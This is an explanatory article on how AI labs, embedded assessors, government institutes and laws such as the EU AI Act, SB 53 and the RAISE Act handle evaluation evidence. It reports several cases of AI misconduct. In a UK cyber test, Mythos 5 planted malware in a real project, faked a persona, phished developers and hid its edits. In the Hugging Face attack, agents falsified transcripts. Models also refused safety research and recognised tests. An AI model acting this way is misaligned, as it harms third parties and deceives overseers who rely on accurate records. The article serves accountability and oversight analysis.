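OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is looking for signs that models try to subvert alignment or controls, whether their own or their successors'. It will examine whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. Transluce is reviewing the internal tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own checks may have missed. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training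 that rewards a model for successful attempts. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

The table compares the two labs' terms. OpenAI's differ from one assessor to another.

| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | A defined subject for each assessor |
| People and time | Six researchers, with continuing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
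| Raw records | Internal tools close to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Transluce: many past transcripts, and raw chains of thought from a handful of models. METR: transcripts and checkpoints from one training run |
| Where the work happens | Anthropic's offices and laptops | On site at OpenAI; Transluce uses OpenAI's devices |
| Payment | None for METR's August–October assessment | None for Transluce; OpenAI pays for computing |
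| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Apollo: pre-approved staff, with limits on publishing what they say |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo: confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Say over publication | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI sees reports first and may ask for time to fix problems |
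| Disputes over redactions | METR may say publicly whether it finds them justified | Transluce can appeal to executives and a board committee |
| Unredacted findings | Anthropic has refused to give METR's acceleration report to MPs | Transluce's go to the same board committee |

At both companies, assessors work on the lab's equipment and can access the transcripts, but the lab keeps custody of them. Like the Hugging Face investigators, an assessor may be unable to go back to the transcripts after the pilot ends, for instance if a critic challenges the report a year later.

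Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in the most detail. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The list is a useful addition to a redaction statement because it also covers evidence that the assessors never saw. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

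A more serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about the models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. If Transluce had found warning signs in June in the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, under these terms it could have told OpenAI and the board committee but not Hugging Face or the public.

That committee is the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. It receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and can hear complaints about access and redactions, either directly or after OpenAI's executives have dealt with them. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 named nobody for this role. The committee is still part of OpenAI's structure, but management can no longer keep findings from the people meant to oversee it.

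Apollo says it cannot publish information from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the posts in which Apollo describes this unusual rule in its terms.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo may look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it finds the gap, it can report it, subject to redaction. If the records are unclear, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. OpenAI may decline. Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't disclose what the engineer said.

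Such a rule is sensible because people get things wrong in casual conversation, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer it may later have to defend. But it also gives OpenAI control over the information that is missing from the files. Another rule may discourage employees from talking at all. If an employee who is not on the pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so such an employee could not discuss a worry about the company without the company knowing.

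OpenAI's right to ask for time before publication comes from a document it released in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles would give labs time to fix findings before they are published. Security researchers routinely wait before describing a flaw that someone could exploit. The case for waiting is weaker if the finding is that a past training run rewarded deception, since no attacker could use that and there may be nothing left to fix.

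Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although the company will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may help make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that OpenAI reportedly tried to buy recently is not an obvious choice to tell the public whether those models are safe.

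### How far this is from being an employee

Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI more sharply. Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx added that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

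Transcripts record what a model did, but not how the staff interpreted it. To learn what OpenAI's on-call staff knew in June, when they saw no need to stop a suspicious run, an outsider would want the messages they wrote at the time. Interviews months later are a poor substitute, especially if the company chooses who can be interviewed.

Apollo Research had asked for more on 29 September 2026, when it argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. Evaluators had usually received the final version of a model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo added that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use and how it reacts to a warning.

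Seven weeks later, Apollo accepted a pilot with what it calls "scoped rules of access". The pilot meets part of the September argument, because it covers training and internal use as well as final tests. Apollo writes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that an essential part of the deal is OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know which questions it could not assess.

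OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models most important for checking the company's safety claims.

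One argument for starting narrow is that a team of six with four months can probably learn more about one well-chosen question than about a whole company. OpenAI also has good reason to be careful with its most sensitive systems. But a defined scope works best for problems somebody already suspects. The Hugging Face investigators, for example, discovered the falsified transcripts only on the visit when they had the wider set.

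The lack of standards also doesn't explain the gap between the pledge and the pilots, because there were no standards when Altman made the pledge either. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly don't satisfy the pledge. He is still glad they exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to hold them, and he hopes they will lead to the access Altman described. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

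### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, made a similar comparison in September when he called for embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. The daily work may well be similar. Resident examiners work in a bank's offices, read its internal files, talk to its staff and get to know the business over months or years.

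METR's researchers have access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and Anthropic can withdraw it. By contrast, Section 481 of Title 12 of the US Code gives an examiner of a national bank the power to examine all of the bank's affairs thoroughly and to question its officers and agents under oath. Another federal law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an examination. The bank cannot limit the examiner to selected files or cut off access after an unwelcome finding.

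Ownership of the records also differs. A bank keeps its own books, but the regulator owns the examination report, including any copy held at the bank, and the bank generally may not publish it. At Anthropic, METR owns its judgement but needs the company's agreement to release much of the evidence behind it.

METR is more open than bank regulators, which normally keep their resident examiners' findings secret, partly because bad news could start a run on a bank. METR publishes its conclusions and can publicly criticise Anthropic's redactions. But a regulator can decide to release its files when something goes wrong. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of the bank, along with letters its examiners had sent to the bank's management.

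Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR lacks the staff to check Anthropic, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company to be independent. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside from the audit.

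Since 2004, US law has generally barred a bank's senior examiners from taking a job at that bank for a year after they leave the regulator. The law doesn't cover AI evaluators, such as the one who was in job talks with Anthropic while assessing it. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots do include "cool off periods" and disclosures of conflicts of interest.

METR's funding is less of a concern. It takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, whereas national banks pay the fees that fund their main regulator. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still depends on the labs for access, which donors can't provide.

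Gyges wrote in September, before METR had published anything from its time inside Anthropic. METR's November report found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The report prompted calls for new regulation and led a parliamentary committee to demand the evidence. Publishing such findings is some check on a company, even without legal powers. But Anthropic decides whether Byrne's committee can read the full report. If the report belonged to a regulator, the regulator would make that decision.

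## What government AI institutes receive and keep

AISI and CAISI depend on what the labs agree to give them, unlike a bank regulator, which can demand a bank's files. Country News reports that AISI gets advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major labs. CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute. The government's announcement said these agreements gave it access to major new models before and after their release, but did not mention transcripts, chains of thought or how long anyone would keep them. The UK government published memorandums of understanding with the same two companies in 2025, but these are short, non-binding statements of shared aims.

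AISI's published tests show that, in practice, it often receives a model before the public does and in a less restricted form. In 2026, for example, it tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 in collaboration with Anthropic. It can also switch off the labs' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Both labs said in September 2025 that they had also given the two institutes non-public information about the design of their safeguards.

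Access to the chain of thought varies by lab and even by test. AISI did not have the full reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 when it studied cheating. It had the full reasoning of several Claude models for a study of sabotage. But when it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026, it got summaries of the reasoning written by a smaller Anthropic model.

AISI runs its tests from its own machines, so it holds the transcripts, including whatever reasoning the lab sends. It does not hold the model, which usually stays on the lab's servers. The table shows how this affects what the public could request from AISI under the UK's Freedom of Information Act.

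| Evidence | Who holds it | Could a request to AISI reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript of a test AISI ran | AISI, and possibly the lab | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Reasoning the lab sent, in full or summarised | AISI, and possibly the lab | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Reasoning the lab kept back | The lab | No |
| Confidential document the lab sent to AISI | Both | AISI holds it, but could usually refuse |
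| Document AISI's staff read on the lab's systems without copying | The lab | No, apart from any notes they took |

### Three models with their reasoning and one without

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would secretly undermine AI safety research. They had the full chain of thought for Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

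Each model played a research assistant inside a frontier lab. It might have to produce training data that would make an AI model less inclined to preserve itself, or choose monitors for that model's activity. In some scenarios that model was the assistant itself. An assistant that disliked the purpose of the research could do a subtly bad job. Sonnet 4.5 played the human user and supplied the results of the assistant's commands. If the assistant refused or said it suspected a test, Sonnet could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

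The tests had to look realistic, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for that reason. AISI therefore imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, after working out its tools and behaviour by intercepting the requests it sent to Anthropic's servers. For comparison, the researchers used the logs they had, which recorded AISI staff working with Claude Code. Logs from Anthropic's researchers would have been a closer match for an assistant inside a lab. When the simulated assistant was given similar everyday tasks, the Claude model that was best at telling the simulation from the real logs did so 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise.

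Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a small share of the conversations, but people who read a sample of these judged them all to be false alarms. The model had usually done something less than ideal for a defensible reason. The researchers' best guess is that it had misunderstood the scenario, though they could not completely rule out sabotage.

It is much easier to judge whether a model acted deliberately when its reasoning is available. If a model recommends a weak monitor, the recommendation looks the same whether it was a mistake or deliberate sabotage. A chain of thought may show which it was, though it could also omit the motive. For GPT-5, the researchers had only the model's visible messages and actions.

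The gap is clearest in how often the models said they might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 said so in 36.3% of cases and the early Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did. Souly and colleagues caution that they could not see GPT-5's reasoning and that it writes less text when it uses tools, so they were less likely to spot any suspicion.

The zero is slightly informative, because a model's suspicions can show up in its ordinary messages. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests in 26.5% of cases even with its reasoning switched off. But GPT-5 could still have suspected a test in every scenario and behaved well because of it. AISI could report how often suspicion came up in the Claude models and allow for it, but for GPT-5 it could conclude only that it had seen no sabotage in these scenarios.

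The researchers had not set out to study refusals, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the safety research at all. Opus refused less often with reasoning switched on, and its chains of thought also helped explain why. It sometimes considered refusing, then decided it was overthinking and should just do the task.

The study's summary states that GPT-5's reasoning was missing, but its headline finding covers all four models together. A reader who remembers only "no sabotage" would miss that the result for GPT-5 rests on much less evidence than the results for the other three.

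Having the transcripts also didn't guarantee that AISI could keep using the model. In one comparison, the researchers had to use the released Opus 4.5 instead of the early version because of "availability issues". They expected this to make little difference because the two had behaved very similarly on related measures.

### An incident in AISI's own records

In July 2026 AISI became the main holder of evidence about an incident it had helped to cause. It was testing seven models on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). It had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the labs' cyber classifiers. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, which disguises where internet traffic comes from.

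Mythos 5 had mistaken a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub for part of the exercise. It proposed a change that contained hidden malware, invented a second person to vouch for it and emailed the project's developers to hurry them. A member of the public spotted the malware, and the developers never accepted the change. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Staff then checked all 122 runs using automated scans and manual review. The runs contained more than 212,000 messages, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. Staff found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

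AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the alert, in its *Incident Report* and a 35-page technical report. It acknowledged that some of the instructions had wrongly ruled out the intended solution, that nobody had been watching the runs live, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. The technical report includes a timeline of the worst run and extracts from Mythos 5's reasoning, including one, quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, that describes GitHub as probably "genuinely real".

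AISI withheld the name of the project and, in the extracts that Willison reproduces, replaced the names of people and accounts with placeholders. That seems right, since the developers had only maintained some software. AISI's reason for not naming the other five models is less clear. Perhaps some were unreleased, or AISI did not want to draw attention to models that had followed the rules. Without the names, readers cannot tell which labs' models followed the rules under the same conditions.

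AISI also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. This protected anyone who might have run the malware, but it removed evidence that outsiders could have examined. The agent had already rewritten some of the code's history to hide what it had done. AISI's transcripts, and whatever GitHub kept, are now probably the best record of what was there.

That record still lacks the full reasoning. At one point the smaller model summarising Mythos 5's thoughts seemed to refuse to continue, writing that it would not help with plans involving social engineering or compromised accounts, and then resumed. AISI took this as a sign that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The inference is reasonable, but it rests partly on another model's reaction to the reasoning, and only someone with the original text could check it.

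The investigation also reversed the usual roles, with a lab reading a government's evidence. On 23 October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended scope. AISI's August report had said that no agent attacked its systems. Anthropic found that in six of the runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had given the agent that computer to work on and may not count it as one of its own systems. Even so, the August report alone would have made the agent's behavior look better than Anthropic's findings did.

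AISI (2026) published its own follow-up the same day. The underlying paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned on faulty grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other labs. The original transcripts already contained some of this reasoning, but AISI had to run Mythos 5 again to find out how it would answer direct questions. AISI therefore needed continued access to the models as well as custody of the records.

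AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer ones behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better training might have contributed to the improvement, while AISI could not rule out that the newer models had recognised they were being tested. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its own explanation, which may still be correct, but without AISI's separate work the public would have had only that explanation.

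Outsiders still know little about how the institute handled the affair. AISI declined Scientific American's interview requests for *AI agents went rogue again*, and the government did not make its staff available. The Cabinet Office did not immediately tell The Record whether anyone had contacted the police about possible computer crimes. AISI announced that METR would carry out an independent review, which was still pending in late October.

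AISI has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, close to four million messages, for similar behaviour, which it could do only because it had kept them.

### What the public can ask for

Voluntary agreements are the first obstacle for anyone outside government who wants this evidence. A lab that shares something in confidence can stop sharing if the institute discloses it. In Britain and the United States, however, freedom-of-information laws apply to the institutes but generally not to private evaluators.

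If a researcher asked AISI for the nine Mythos 5 transcripts, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 would apply because AISI holds them. AISI could remove the developers' names as personal data. It could also withhold passages whose release would harm Anthropic's commercial interests or national security, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the interest in disclosure. The exemption for confidential information is stronger, but it covers only information AISI obtained from someone else. It fits a safeguards document from Anthropic well and a transcript of AISI's own test less well, although Anthropic could argue that the reasoning in the transcript came from the company.

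Hazardous detail would probably be withheld too, since the malware and the methods for getting round GitHub's checks could help a criminal. Anything supplied by or relating to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is exempt from disclosure regardless of the public interest.

The researcher could appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal, and either can order disclosure. A minister can override such an order in some circumstances, though the courts have made this difficult. The process is slow, but a researcher turned down by METR or Apollo has no equivalent appeal.

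US law draws a similar line between what an agency holds and what it only has access to. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded diabetes study. The government had the right to obtain the data but never did, and the Supreme Court ruled that they were not agency records. By the same logic, the public would have no right to obtain from CAISI a chain of thought that its staff read on a lab's screen but did not copy. Even if CAISI took a copy, it might be able to withhold that copy under the broad exemption for confidential commercial information. Since a 2019 ruling, that exemption has covered information that a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy.

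Classification can keep the remaining records from the public. In the United States, properly classified information is exempt from disclosure, and judges usually defer to the government on what qualifies. In Britain, a "secret" marking does not itself exempt a document, but material that deserves the marking will usually be exempt on national security grounds. If an institute tests whether a model can help build a weapon, the public may therefore not see its most important transcripts for decades.

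### Open by default, with some things held back

The institutes' own guidance calls for more disclosure than the law requires. In a paper on sharing information, published by ISED, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should explain what a test was for, how they ran it, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the results are and whether they have any conflict of interest. Otherwise, readers who see only a score may think one model is better than another when there is no real evidence of it. A score of 83 out of 100, for example, could easily reflect a true ability anywhere from 74% to 89%.

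The exceptions are for material that would help an attacker or spoil the test. An evaluator with a set of weapons questions should keep the questions private but describe how it wrote and checked them, perhaps with harmless invented examples. It should also keep a large share of ordinary test questions private, because labs could use published ones to generate similar training data. The paper describes institutes as well suited to holding these private questions.

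This is a sensible division, but the paper is mostly about methods and results. It doesn't discuss how long to keep transcripts or who should check that an evaluator withheld only what was dangerous. Its list of things to withhold also doesn't include bystanders' names, which AISI had good reason to leave out in August. Under the paper's minimum, though, AISI should have named the other five models or explained why it couldn't.

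The international network of institutes, to which AISI and CAISI both belong, has agreed on similar principles. As AISI summarises them, evaluators should report each test separately, explain their choices and make it possible in principle for others to repeat the work. In practice, outsiders could not repeat the July tests on the same terms, because the versions of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that AISI used are not on sale. In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for outside evaluators. The document does not bind the labs, and members have not agreed on how flexible a standard report should be. CAISI has published its own template.

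### The case for public custody

A government institute has advantages as a keeper of evidence. It doesn't need to win customers or donors, and its staff can get the security clearances needed for tests that involve weapons. Public-records laws also limit what it can destroy. A US agency needs an approved schedule before it disposes of records, and in Britain it is a crime to destroy requested information to prevent its release. Institutes can still make mistakes. AISI's July tests were a serious security lapse, though there is no sign that they exposed any evidence.

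Governments can also redirect their institutes. In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names and steered them further towards national security. The Record reports that the Cabinet Office now oversees AISI, although AISI's website still placed it in the science department in October. There is no public evidence that a minister has suppressed a result. But a government that wants investment from a lab, or sees the lab as a national asset, has a reason to keep quiet about the lab's failures, and an institute inside that government is badly placed to object.

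The dependence on labs is the more immediate problem. On 9 September 2026, five weeks after AISI's report on Mythos 5, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get new models from either company, which was Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

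The timing doesn't prove that this was punishment for an embarrassing report, though it may look that way. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its controls after the incident. A careful company might well hesitate to send a powerful model back to a place where the last one had attacked third parties. The two companies also went on to publish or contribute to other outside assessments that autumn.

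AISI still had its transcripts of Mythos 5, and no lab could take them away. It had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before release, and the early evidence about that model came from Anthropic. The company reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, but cautioned that the simulation does not predict real-world behaviour.

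## Record-keeping laws and court orders

Anthropic and OpenAI could decline to send their new models to AISI in September 2026 because their agreements with governments are voluntary. Laws and court orders leave them less choice. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that makes labs document how they test their most capable models. Only the EU's rules routinely give a regulator some of the transcripts.

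### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, document the tests and report serious incidents.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to postpone the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

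The EU AI Act is brief about what test records must contain. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. A lab can sign the Code to show that it complies with the Act, or prove its compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

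Under the safety chapter, a lab has to give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market, or shortly afterwards in some cases. The lab may not redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it. The report describes how the lab ran and scored each relevant evaluation and how it drew out the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, which for an agent can mean whole runs. The lab also has to include any particular run that materially affects how it understands a risk.

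Random selection prevents the lab from choosing flattering examples, but a sample of five can easily miss a rare problem. In the invented test from the start of this account, a model attempted 100 hacking tasks, 20 runs failed because of a broken tool, and 4 passes came from a copied answer. Five random transcripts would include at least one broken-tool run about 68% of the time, but a copied answer only about 19% of the time (1 − (96·95·94·93·92)/(100·99·98·97·96)). The AI Office would need 52 of the 100 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one copied answer. It can ask for a larger random sample later, but officials have to suspect something before they ask.

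The lab must also be able to find the transcripts when officials ask for them. The Code requires it to keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but sets no such period for the complete set of transcripts. A lab that deleted them after a month would struggle to supply a larger random sample, so the Code implies a duty to keep them, though a lawyer could dispute how long that duty lasts.

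The Code gives outside evaluators more rights than the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 do. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk before release, unless it is similar to a model already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody suitable. After release, they must give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and its chain of thought. A lab can generally delay publication of those evaluators' findings by at most 30 business days, whereas the excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI to approve publication.

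The deadline for a lab's first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadline is counted from when the lab learns that its model was involved. The lab then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It records the chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and keeps the information it gathers for at least five years.

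OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July, so by that timetable it would have had until 25 July to report the attack on Hugging Face. The timetable may not have applied, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

The AI Office can get more information than a lab chooses to put in its report. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand the lab's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission would then have its own transcripts, as AISI does, without needing the lab's consent.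 A lab that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The public gets much less. Officials must protect trade secrets, and the Code requires labs to publish only summaries of their Model Reports, with sensitive material removed, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California's SB 53

California's law mainly governs what developers publish. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of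 their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

A developer can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security. It must then explain the redaction and keep the unredacted material for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. This is the law's main rule on keeping evidence, and it covers only what the developer wrote in the document. If a lab summarises 10,000 transcripts in a paragraph and then redacts that paragraph, it has to keep the paragraph but can delete the transcripts.

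Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Under this wording, a lab that carries out fewer assessments has less to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such rules can reward labs for skipping assessments or doing them less rigorously unless the law also sets minimum requirements.

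A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use, but the developer does not have to attach logs. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the office's annual report, first due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information.

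SB 53 gives the office no power to demand transcripts. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation and has separate powers to investigate companies. The law also protects lab employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, which gives the state another way to learn what a lab's records contain. Embedded assessors employed by METR or Apollo are not employees of the lab, so this protection probably doesn't cover them.

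*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. So far the law provides for the companies' role much better than for the public checks. A state official who has a summary but no right to the underlying records can check whether the summary is consistent with the lab's other statements, but not whether it is true.

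### The clause New York removed

New York came close to requiring more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have made large developers record the specific tests they used to assess a model, and the results. The record would have needed "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and developers would have had to keep it while the model was deployed and for five years afterward.

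The final law omits that clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing them on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with a new one. Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers have to keep only the original text of passages they redacted from published documents, for five years, as in California.

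The loss is real, but the original clause was weaker than it may sound. A lab could arguably have met it by keeping the questions, settings and scores without every transcript, and repeating a test does not recover the first run. The bill also gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division a right to see the developer's safety protocol on request, but not its test records. Still, those records would have existed if a court later wanted them.

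The amendment also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In return, it created an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law. Developers must report a critical safety incident to this office within 72 hours, far sooner than in California, and send it quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. The office can adopt rules requiring further reports, including information gathered after an incident. The office could use such rules to obtain some of the detail the legislature removed, although the amended Act does not mention transcripts.

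The reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. The office can pass them to other government bodies, and from 2028 it will publish anonymised totals.

### An attack below the threshold

On 21 July, OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, one day after recognising the agents as its own. That was sooner than any of these laws would have required, though the incident may not have been reportable under California's law.

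SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident in the same way. Arnold and Llerena point out that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In July, they thought the attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all. They noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

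On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, the outside investigators published their evidence that agents had falsified results in their transcripts to fool the supposed scorer. That evidence makes the deception condition much easier to meet. The condition about catastrophic risk is still debatable, since the attack injured nobody.

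The definition of a reportable incident is flawed because it depends on what the model was trying to do, and the best evidence of that is in transcripts the lab holds. The state therefore has to rely on the lab's reading of the transcripts to learn whether there is anything worth requesting. Arnold and Llerena want labs to report surprising or dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt, and regulators to be able to demand details afterwards. To keep the burden manageable, they suggest a brief first notice and longer deadlines for incidents that don't need an urgent response.

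New York's original bill would have handled the attack better. Its list of incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A lab could still have disputed whether the attack gave such evidence, but not by arguing that nobody had been injured.

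A bill in Congress would go further. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Representative Trahan, would count loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not it injures anyone. The bill reached the House on 23 July 2026 and is under deliberation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026). The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the federal government has opposed state laws on frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. California and New York can let labs follow federal reporting rules instead of state ones if the federal rules are at least as strict.

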